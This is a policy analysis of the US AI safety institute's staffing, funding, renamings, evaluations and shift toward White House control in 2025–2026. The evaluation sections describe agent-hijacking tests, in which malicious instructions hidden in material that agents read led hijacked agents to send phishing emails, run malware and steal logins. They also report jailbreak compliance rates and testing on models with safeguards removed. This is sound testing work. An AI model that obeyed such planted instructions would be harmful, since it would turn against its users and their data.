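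The agency studies link closure mainly to the president. Berry and colleagues add that a change in Congress alone can endanger a programme, because Congress funds it. A university that tests models under a NIST grant could therefore lose its funding after a midterm election, even if the president, NIST and the institute all remained in place. However, their study tracks programmes rather than the people those programmes paid, so if a university team lost one grant and carried on with another, the data would show only that the first programme had ended.

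### Who leaves when the president changes

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, studied the careers of more than three million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees, the military departments and classified jobs. They compared departure rates in the first year of each new administration with those in other years, controlling for age, education, length of service, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

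In the 2019 draft of the paper, Bolton and colleagues put the normal departure rate at 6.2% a year for all employees and 8% for career senior executives, the top tier of permanent managers. In a new president's first year, the rate for senior executives rose by 1.6 percentage points, or about 110 extra departures among 7,000 executives. Employees as a whole left slightly less often than usual. Employees in the grades just below the senior executives also left slightly less often, perhaps because their bosses' departures opened up promotions.

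Departures also rose when a liberal agency had a Republican president or a conservative agency had a Democratic one, mostly in the first three years. Agencies were classed as liberal, moderate or conservative using expert ratings. In an agency that ideologically matched the president and ranked high on the president's agenda, about 20% of senior executives would leave over three years with no transition. About 26% would leave with a transition, an ideological mismatch and a low place on the agenda.

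Six extra departures per hundred senior managers over three years would not destroy an agency, but a few chance departures could badly weaken an institute with only three or four senior people. AI's prominence may also help retain staff, since staff were less likely to leave agencies whose subjects featured in the president's State of the Union address. However, the ratings apply to whole agencies, and an administration may dislike one team while approving of the rest of the agency. The data also record only departures from the federal government, so they would not count a tester whom NIST moved to unrelated work.

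Staff who stay through a change of administration may work less well. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records for 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found that the partisan makeup of political appointees shifted strongly with the president's party but that of the civil service did not, so at any given time many officials work for a president they probably did not vote for. They then compared the performance of the same procurement officers, the civil servants who award and manage government contracts, under presidents of different parties. When an officer and the president were on opposite sides, cost overruns on the officer's contracts were higher by about 8% of the average overrun (not of the contract price). They think lower morale is the most likely cause.

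Procurement is very different from red teaming, and party registration is a crude measure of a person's views on AI. But if demoralised testers also put in less effort, the damage would be harder to notice than a cost overrun. Hiring outside testers doesn't avoid the problem, because officials like these procurement officers have to manage the contracts.

A change of party affects the workforce much more in Brazil, where new mayors can replace many local officials. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. Close results are nearly a matter of luck, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike. Where a new party took over, it replaced more managers and ordinary employees, and test scores in the town's schools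 fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Local schools outside the mayor's control showed no such fall.

That last comparison makes a wider local upheaval an unlikely explanation, and the design supports a causal claim better than any of the agency studies does. It can't separate the part of the fall caused by replacing staff from the part caused by other things the new mayor did to the schools. But together with the American results, it suggests that job protection explains much of why US staffing used to be so stable. If so, the older American figures are a poor guide to what happens once a government weakens that protection.

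### The departures of 2025

The federal workforce shrank sharply in Trump's first year back in office. About 335,000 federal employees left during 2025, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* of personnel figures the government released in January 2026. That is about one in seven of a workforce of roughly 2.3 million, more than double the normal rate in Bolton and colleagues' data (which cover a somewhat different set of agencies).

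Those who left included 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health. This was 14% of all such people in the federal workforce at the end of 2024, so highly trained scientists left at about the same rate as everyone else. At the 14 research agencies that *Science* examined closely, departures of these scientists outnumbered arrivals by 11 to 1. Few were formally laid off. Most retired or resigned, which dismissal rules do not prevent, and some did so after the government offered months of paid leave to anyone who agreed to go.

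Government technologists had a similar year. On his first day back in office, Trump renamed the US Digital Service, a White House unit of engineers and designers who repaired government software, the US DOGE Service and gave it to Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. Within about five weeks the administration had dismissed around 40 of the original staff, and 21 more had resigned together in protest. A count of formal closures alone might well miss these departures and record only the change of name.

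### Missing contractors

None of these studies compares in-house experts with contractors. Federal personnel files list only federal employees, so they record a scientist's resignation from NIST but not the breakup of a contractor's team of ten after a cancellation. Agency lists have the same gap. Lewis left out research bodies such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA under contract and which would be useful to compare with an in-house laboratory.

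To compare government staff and contractors fairly, researchers would start with similar specialists in both groups before an election, then record who was still doing the same work two or three years later and whether the government could still use the results. Even that might mislead, because governments don't assign work at random. They may keep the most sensitive testing in-house and contract out what they could most easily do without. If the contractors then lost more people, it could be because of the kind of work they had been given.

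## The US institute in 2025: threatened cuts and a new name

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order under which the Biden administration had set up the US institute. Within a month its director had left, and reporters were writing that most of its staff would soon be gone too. The dismissals in March were much smaller than predicted and reportedly included no technical staff. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute and changed its mission, and in September the institute published a comparison of Chinese and American models.

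### The order and the director

On his first day, Trump cancelled 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He also told two advisers to review what agencies had done under those orders and to undo or amend it where appropriate.

None of this closed the institute. Congress had authorized NIST to research AI and how to measure it, and had already set aside money for the new office, so the work could continue without the order. But the institute no longer had a president's instruction to support it, and it had no statute of its own.

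Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after a year in the post. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that under Kelly the institute had signed agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Whitford's *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* (2025) adds that Kelly had helped write Biden's order while working in the White House. Someone that close to Biden would probably have left under any Republican president, so the departure is weak evidence of hostility to testing. The government also left the institute's staff out of the AI summit in Paris that month, which is a clearer sign of the institute's low standing.

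### 497 threatened, 73 dismissed

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, and that this meant the institute was "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, more cautiously put the number at up to roughly 500. It noted that officials had not settled the scope and said only that institute staff "could also face cuts".

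Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, and neither had a figure for cuts at the institute. Axios seems to have inferred its stronger claim from which employees were targeted. Meyer explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) that NIST planned to dismiss probationary employees, who made up most of the institute's staff. The planned cut was about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, but it could have removed most of the institute's staff.

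In early March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number reported in February. Axios found that 42 of them worked in the semiconductor subsidy (CHIPS) offices and that none were technical staff.

| | Reported plan, February | Reported dismissals, March |
|---|---|---|
| Probationary staff across NIST | 497 | 73 |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of incentives staff, 67% of research staff | 42 people |
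| Technical staff | Included 74 postdoctoral researchers | None |
| US institute | "Gutted" | No separate figure |

The institute may still have lost people. Axios did not say where the other 31 worked, and some could have been the institute's administrators or policy staff. The count also covers only one round of dismissals, so it leaves out anyone who resigned after reading in February that their job was about to be cut.

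It is unclear why the plan shrank. One possible reason is that Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate confirmed as commerce secretary on the day of the first reports, had a use for the institute. At his confirmation hearing, he had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted AI standards that the rest of the world would follow. Another possible reason is that opponents had filed a series of lawsuits against the administration over its mass dismissals.

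The institute also had defenders outside government. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the savings would be trivial and that the government would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Carson's argument was closer to the administration's priorities, and competition with China became a large part of the institute's new mission four months later.

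### What is known about the staff

The institute doesn't publish its headcount, so outsiders can't calculate how many testers it lost. The next best evidence is what happened to the people who led the technical work.

In February 2024 the department had named Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist, as chief technology officer alongside Kelly (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists five more appointments from April, including a chief of staff, a head of international engagement and, most importantly for testing, Paul Christiano as head of AI safety.

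Christiano's job was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models for abilities that matter to national security. He had previously led a team at OpenAI and started the testing project that became METR, a non-profit evaluator. If the administration had wanted to end serious testing, his post would have been an obvious one to cut. But NIST's profile of him, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), dates from before the election, and the February and March reports in Axios, Bloomberg and Fortune mention neither him nor Tabassi. The reports of the dismissals indicate that NIST fired no technical staff, but they don't establish that its leading testers stayed.

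Much of the management at NIST, the institute's parent agency, was temporary. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year. By June Craig Burkhardt was acting director, and the slides in Burkhardt's *NIST Announcements* (2025) list six other officials in acting roles, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel. Acting managers are usually in a weak position to resist a secretary's plans for one of their offices. The institute's own leadership remained unstable too. Chris Fall, whom the administration appointed as its director in April 2026, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

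### The money

The institute's funding was steadier than its leadership. Congress first funded it in March 2024, with up to $10 million for the fiscal year ending that September. The newsletter Ripon Advance reported that two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, welcomed the money. So the institute already had some Republican support under Biden.

The wording was "up to", so NIST could have spent less. The same spending package cut NIST's total budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Democrat Haley Stevens and Republican Jay Obernolte unsuccessfully requested another $10 million.

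In July 2024 the institute received a further $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to the government's technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) calls the money an investment and gives no repayment terms. Stevens called it a "one-time grant". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Any repayments would come out of the institute's later budgets.

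| Fiscal year | From Congress | From the modernization fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | None counted |
| 2025 | About $10 million, carried over | About $5 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2027 (White House request) | $27 million | None counted |

The 2025 figure is partly an inference because Congress funded the government that year through a full-year continuing resolution, which broadly extends the previous year's spending instead of setting new amounts for each office. The split of the fund's money into two equal parts is also inferred from the 2026 total of about $15 million.

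For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The institute does not seem to have been the target, since the president's outline budget proposed maintaining funding for AI research. The House passed the final bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

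Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement accompanying the bill, which gives NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for the institute. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, mistakenly treats the whole $55 million as the institute's budget. Federal Budget IQ also reports that agencies covered by the bill must give 45 days' notice of layoffs and may not cut a programme listed in the accompanying report without the appropriations committees' approval. These protections would slow a repeat of February 2025, but they are part of a yearly spending law and need renewing.

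The institute's budget could still fall by a third without anyone deciding to cut it, because the modernization money runs out after fiscal 2026. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027: an $11 million base and $16 million for faster tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese ones and assessments of AI progress. That is close to the $26 million IFP thinks a minimal institute would need, but IFP estimates that doing all the institute's assigned work would cost at least $84 million a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities and software companies, wrote to House appropriators asking for more money.

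IFP's figures allow a rough guess at the headcount as well. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, adds 10% for other overheads, and then adds another 18% of that total for contracts, grants and computing. If a budget of $15 million follows the same pattern, the number of staff is

15,000,000 ÷ (350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18) ≈ 33.

The real number could be higher if the institute has many junior staff or borrows people from other agencies, and lower if it spends more on computers. The press might never report damaging staff losses from a team this small.

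### Six duties under a new name

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six duties for the institute and keeps it inside NIST.

Under Biden the mission had been broader and less specific. The 2023 founding announcement listed standards for safety, security and testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the three goals of May 2024: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread its practices, and to support institutions and coordination around it.

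| Duty in June 2025 | Position under Biden | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Guidance on AI safety and risk management | Kept, but with security in place of safety |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and tests for national security risks | Kept |
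| Compare American and adversary AI, and track foreign adoption and competition | Not among the stated goals | Added |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not among the stated goals | Added |
| Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | A joint task force with several of these agencies | Kept |
| Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek American dominance of international standards | A global network of AI safety institutes | New purpose for international work |

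The second duty, the core of testing capacity, changed least. NIST had announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In his statement, Lutnick also described the institute as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, a role Biden had already given it in a national security memorandum in October 2024.

The 2025 list omits some of the earlier work. The word "safety" appears in Lutnick's statement only as part of the old name, and authentication of AI-generated content is missing. In his memorandum, Biden had also asked for tests of whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own or automate the building of other dangerous models. Lutnick asked the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Because these are only examples, testers could still study autonomous behaviour,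 but a manager short of money would have good reason to put it last.

International work may have changed less in practice than on paper. NIST has since listed a publication on measurement practices by the renamed network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Technical cooperation with other governments therefore continued, even though the institute was now instructed to oppose some of those governments' regulation.

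Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security", and that standards would no longer limit innovators. This is hard to defend as a description of the institute, which had no power to regulate and whose agreements with companies were voluntary. Lutnick himself had also praised NIST's standards-based approach in January.

Carson, who had called the February plan a gift to China, welcomed the new version. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Carson's group, quotes him describing it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and crediting support from both parties. He also asks lawmakers to give the center enough money and authority. Carson's group wanted the administration to keep the institute, so he had an interest in treating the renaming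 as good news, but his reading fits the center's duties on testing and agreements well.

Carvao read the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk. He argued that an institution's name reflects how people understand its purpose, and that the old name had also stood for public accountability. The missing duties support his reading, but his claim that the new vision puts innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all" goes too far, because the six duties still required the institute to look for dangerous abilities in American models. Carson and Carvao could both be right if the same people went on testing well but for a different purpose.

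### The DeepSeek evaluation

The largest piece of public evidence is the institute's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released on 30 September 2025. The administration had asked the institute to evaluate leading Chinese models in its AI Action Plan, published that July.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Some were public, and the institute had built others with universities and other federal agencies.

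The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost all of the 13 performance benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, but a single model is weak evidence about American prices in general.

The security results were more striking. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while carrying out a user's task, an attack called agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The testers also tried a common form of jailbreaking, which means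 wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These rates are minimums because the testers used a single well-known technique, and a skilled attacker would probably have got the American models to comply more often too.

NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

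This is fairly good evidence that the institute still had technical skill. Agent hijacking tests need working simulated software, realistic tasks and a reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded. The institute had published work on running such tests in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, and nine months later it was using them to compare models. A team that had lost all its testers in March would have struggled to do that. But universities and other agencies helped to build the private benchmarks, so it is unclear from the results how much of the skill was in-house.

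The evaluation is much weaker evidence about access. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models, and the American ones were already public, so no company had to show the institute a model before release. That summer, the institute's testers worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and found two security flaws that the company then fixed. This better evidence shows that access to at least one leading American developer survived the change of president.

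The purpose of the testing had changed. In late 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly to find out whether they had dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The DeepSeek evaluation compared American and Chinese models to see which were better, cheaper, safer to use and more popular. NIST's account of the findings covers cyber abilities but not biological or chemical weapons, which were still on Lutnick's list. The questions about foreign adoption and propaganda correspond closely to the two duties he had added in June.

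Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements support only the narrower claim that these three DeepSeek models were behind on most tasks and much easier to misuse. His political endorsement doesn't make the scores wrong, but it gave readers more reason to wonder whether the institute could publish an unwelcome result.

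A later evaluation offers some reassurance about the institute's freedom to report its findings. In 2026 the institute tested DeepSeek V4, and NIST published scores in which the Chinese model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a science benchmark and two mathematics benchmarks, so the testers had evidently not arranged for it to lose everywhere. But the institute judged OpenAI's best model stronger on most tests, so this was only a mild test of that freedom. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the White House or a large American developer would be a harder test, and the reported pause of June 2026 made it less likely that the institute could do so.

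## The US institute in 2026: directors, publication and White House control

The US institute worked under the same president throughout 2026, but between April and November it lost two directors, was ordered to stop publishing its evaluations, changed its name and began reporting informally to the White House. It also signed testing agreements with three more AI companies and kept producing competent evaluations.

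### New agreements and a count of 40

On 5 May 2026 the institute announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the institute had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It now had agreements with five leading American developers, up from two when Trump took office. All five agreements are voluntary, and the article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose their terms.

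According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the institute versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn about its safeguards but not whether it could have carried out the attack. These versions let them measure that ability directly. Companies take some risk in sharing them, so the practice suggests a fair amount of trust.

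Specialists from other agencies, including the departments of defence and energy, can join the tests through a task force called TRAINS. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models would be tested in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements support such tests.

NIST said in the same announcement that the institute had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. By then NIST had published results from about five of them, or roughly one in eight: the two joint tests with Britain in late 2024, the first DeepSeek comparison, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (on a Chinese model from November 2025), and a second DeepSeek report that came out four days before the announcement.

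The 40 evaluations also include work done under Biden, and NIST did not explain what it counts as an evaluation. If nearly all came after the first company agreements in August 2024, the institute was finishing about two a month. A team of perhaps 33 people would struggle to do weeks of expert red teaming on each model at that pace, so many of the 40 were probably automated tests.

### How the institute scored DeepSeek V4

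NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the second report on DeepSeek, is the best public evidence of the institute's methods in 2026. It estimates that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures showed it level with American models that were only two months old.

To combine many tests into one score, the institute borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of solving the task is

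p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. The testers fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The last column below applies that scale to a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

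| Model | Score | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1260 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 999 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 749 | 43% |

The margins of error are between 27 and 46 points, so the last two models are too close to rank with confidence.

Much of the disagreement with DeepSeek came from the choice of tests. The institute fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so developers had little chance to train on them. One of these was PortBench, built by the institute, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on it, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5, and a company reporting on its own model has little reason to include a test on which it trails its competitors.

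A single score hides differences between skills. DeepSeek V4 solved at least 96% of the problems on three mathematics benchmarks, close to GPT-5.5. But it solved only about 32% of a set of hacking challenges, an estimate the testers based on a subset of them, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The hacking result is more useful than the overall lag for judging the risk of cyberattacks.

The report also gives some idea of what the institute could do by itself. It ran DeepSeek V4 on rented high-end chips and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that its setup worked. It had its own benchmarks and enough computing power, but for tests in which a model acts as an agent, it relied on Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK institute maintains.

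### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the institute. Burns was out after four days, and there are two accounts of what happened.

MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration and the company were in open dispute at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

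*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's version, in which Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave the institute, but a note at the end says that line was removed, which fits the claim that he had not properly started.

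These accounts conflict over whether Burns ever held the job, but not over the reason, because the department didn't give one. The Post's explanation is plausible given the dispute, but the administration did not consistently avoid Anthropic. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was using the company's Mythos model at the time.

If the Post is right, the damage goes beyond the loss of one director. Many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, as Paul Christiano had. They would have to consider whether they could lose a government job because of a quarrel between the White House and a former employer.

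Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Commerce's April statement had introduced him as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, with no indication that the post was temporary.

Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News ran an Associated Press story about the institute, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

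Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so he can't give the institute the attention a full-time director would. But he outranks any director the institute has had, and a June executive order had given his NIST post a role in the government's new testing process.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigned, and to whom

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. It set up a voluntary process for models that might be dangerously good at hacking. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), agencies develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and a threshold score. If a model reaches the threshold, the NSA director can designate it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, and the first release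 would go to "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with the government.

Companies can decline, and the order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access.

| Body | Main tasks under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs; help develop the benchmarks |
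| NSA | Help develop the benchmarks; decide which models are covered |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Order civilian agencies to strengthen their defences; widen access to AI security tools; help develop the benchmarks |
| Commerce, through the director of NIST | Help develop the benchmarks |

The institute's role comes from the last row. Defense One notes that the phrase "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" was missing from the earlier draft, so its addition was evidently deliberate. The phrase keeps Commerce's share of the work close to the institute but gives the institute no decisions to make. The NSA's director designates the covered models and, according to a letter published in June by Senator Budd's office (2026), also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

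The institute kept its voluntary agreements. NIST's page for it, under its latest name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists it as the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The order's benchmarks cover only hacking, so testing for biological and chemical weapons risks stayed with the institute and its partner agencies.

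This division of labour is defensible because the NSA has expert hackers and secret intelligence that a standards agency lacks. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

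The process requires the government to benchmark a model before designating it, but the 30 days of access come after designation. The institute's agreements already bring in unreleased models, so they are one obvious way to get a model in time.

### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

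That concern would justify withholding details such as which attack got past a model's safeguards. But an overall score is much less useful to an attacker, and the institute could have cut the dangerous details and published the rest.

Senator Budd's letter of 26 June argues for publication without opposing secrecy in general. Budd supports the NSA's new role and wants the agency and the institute to work together. One of his arguments is that the institute's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and only copied Lutnick, who is formally the official in charge.

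Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. In November, the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

By then the institute had published several reports. The first, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the model on 16 June, and the testers finished their assessment on 8 July. They rated its hacking ability as similar to that of an American model from February. They also found that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. The concern about misuse might have kept such findings secret, but NIST released a full assessment with technical appendices as well as a summary.

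Later in July the institute and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institute later published an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in August. The Associated Press therefore exaggerated when it reported in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research".

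Still, all three models are Chinese. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause, lifted it quietly or approved each report separately, and nobody has said publicly which. As of early December, NIST's list of the institute's publications included no evaluation of an American model since the pause. The only publications listed after the GLM-5.3 evaluation were guidance, including a set of practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing.

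But the institute was hardly publishing on American models before June either. The three evaluations it released between Trump's return and the pause all covered Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison. Its last full public evaluations of new American models were the joint tests with Britain in late 2024. So the pause changed the public record less than the news coverage suggested. Its larger effect may have been to stop the institute from reporting on American models just as three more companies had agreed to provide theirs.

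The newest item on the list is a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system helps people do harmful things they would otherwise find difficult. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. So the institute was still sharing its methods, which other testers can use even without seeing its results.

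### A third name and a White House reporting line

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", which is now the administration's term for artificial intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump ordered the executive branch to adopt the term, then announced a task force with that name. NIST had renamed its general AI topic page, created in 2017, *Super intelligence* by 30 September, and news reports were calling the institute CAISSI by mid-October.

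This renaming is less significant than the one in June 2025, which came with new duties. This time every agency had to change its vocabulary, and the institute's page under its new name describes much the same job, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The change in who directs the staff matters more. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the institute.

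If that is right, shared control began around April, when Burns was removed and Fall appointed. It would also explain why Cairncross could tell the institute in June to stop publishing, and why Budd wrote to the two White House officials rather than Lutnick.

Two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account in November, saying that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither makes clear whether the three people have a new workplace, a new employer or only a new supervisor. The institute is still legally part of NIST.

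Cairncross left in November, within weeks of the report that named him as one of the two supervisors. Trump had meanwhile made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal work on AI. The institute therefore had an acting head and an unsettled chain of command above him.

### The case for closeness and the case against it

Supporters of the arrangement think that being near the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. The claim about prominence is persuasive. In June, the White House designed a national testing process that gave the institute only a small part, and officials later complained of poor coordination. Testers who work with the people making such decisions can point out duplicated work before the president signs an order, and can get an urgent finding to someone who can act on it.

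The argument about money is weaker. Congress decides the budget, and the White House had asked for a large increase for 2027 before anyone reported the move. White House support may help persuade Republicans in Congress, but members who already suspect political interference may want to attach conditions.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. So far, no one has publicly identified a result that the White House altered. The June pause is an example of muting, even if the institute later published some reports.

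The White House may favour the industry as a whole, but it also has disputes with particular companies. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations early access to Mythos, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power. Officials involved in such a dispute have an interest in what the testers find, and the company may hesitate to hand over a model with its safeguards removed.

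The White House also has its own policy to defend. In September Trump asked AI companies to sign a voluntary safety pact based on "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. The institute is an obvious choice for that job, but if it found that the pact was failing, its officials would be reporting this to the White House that had promoted it.

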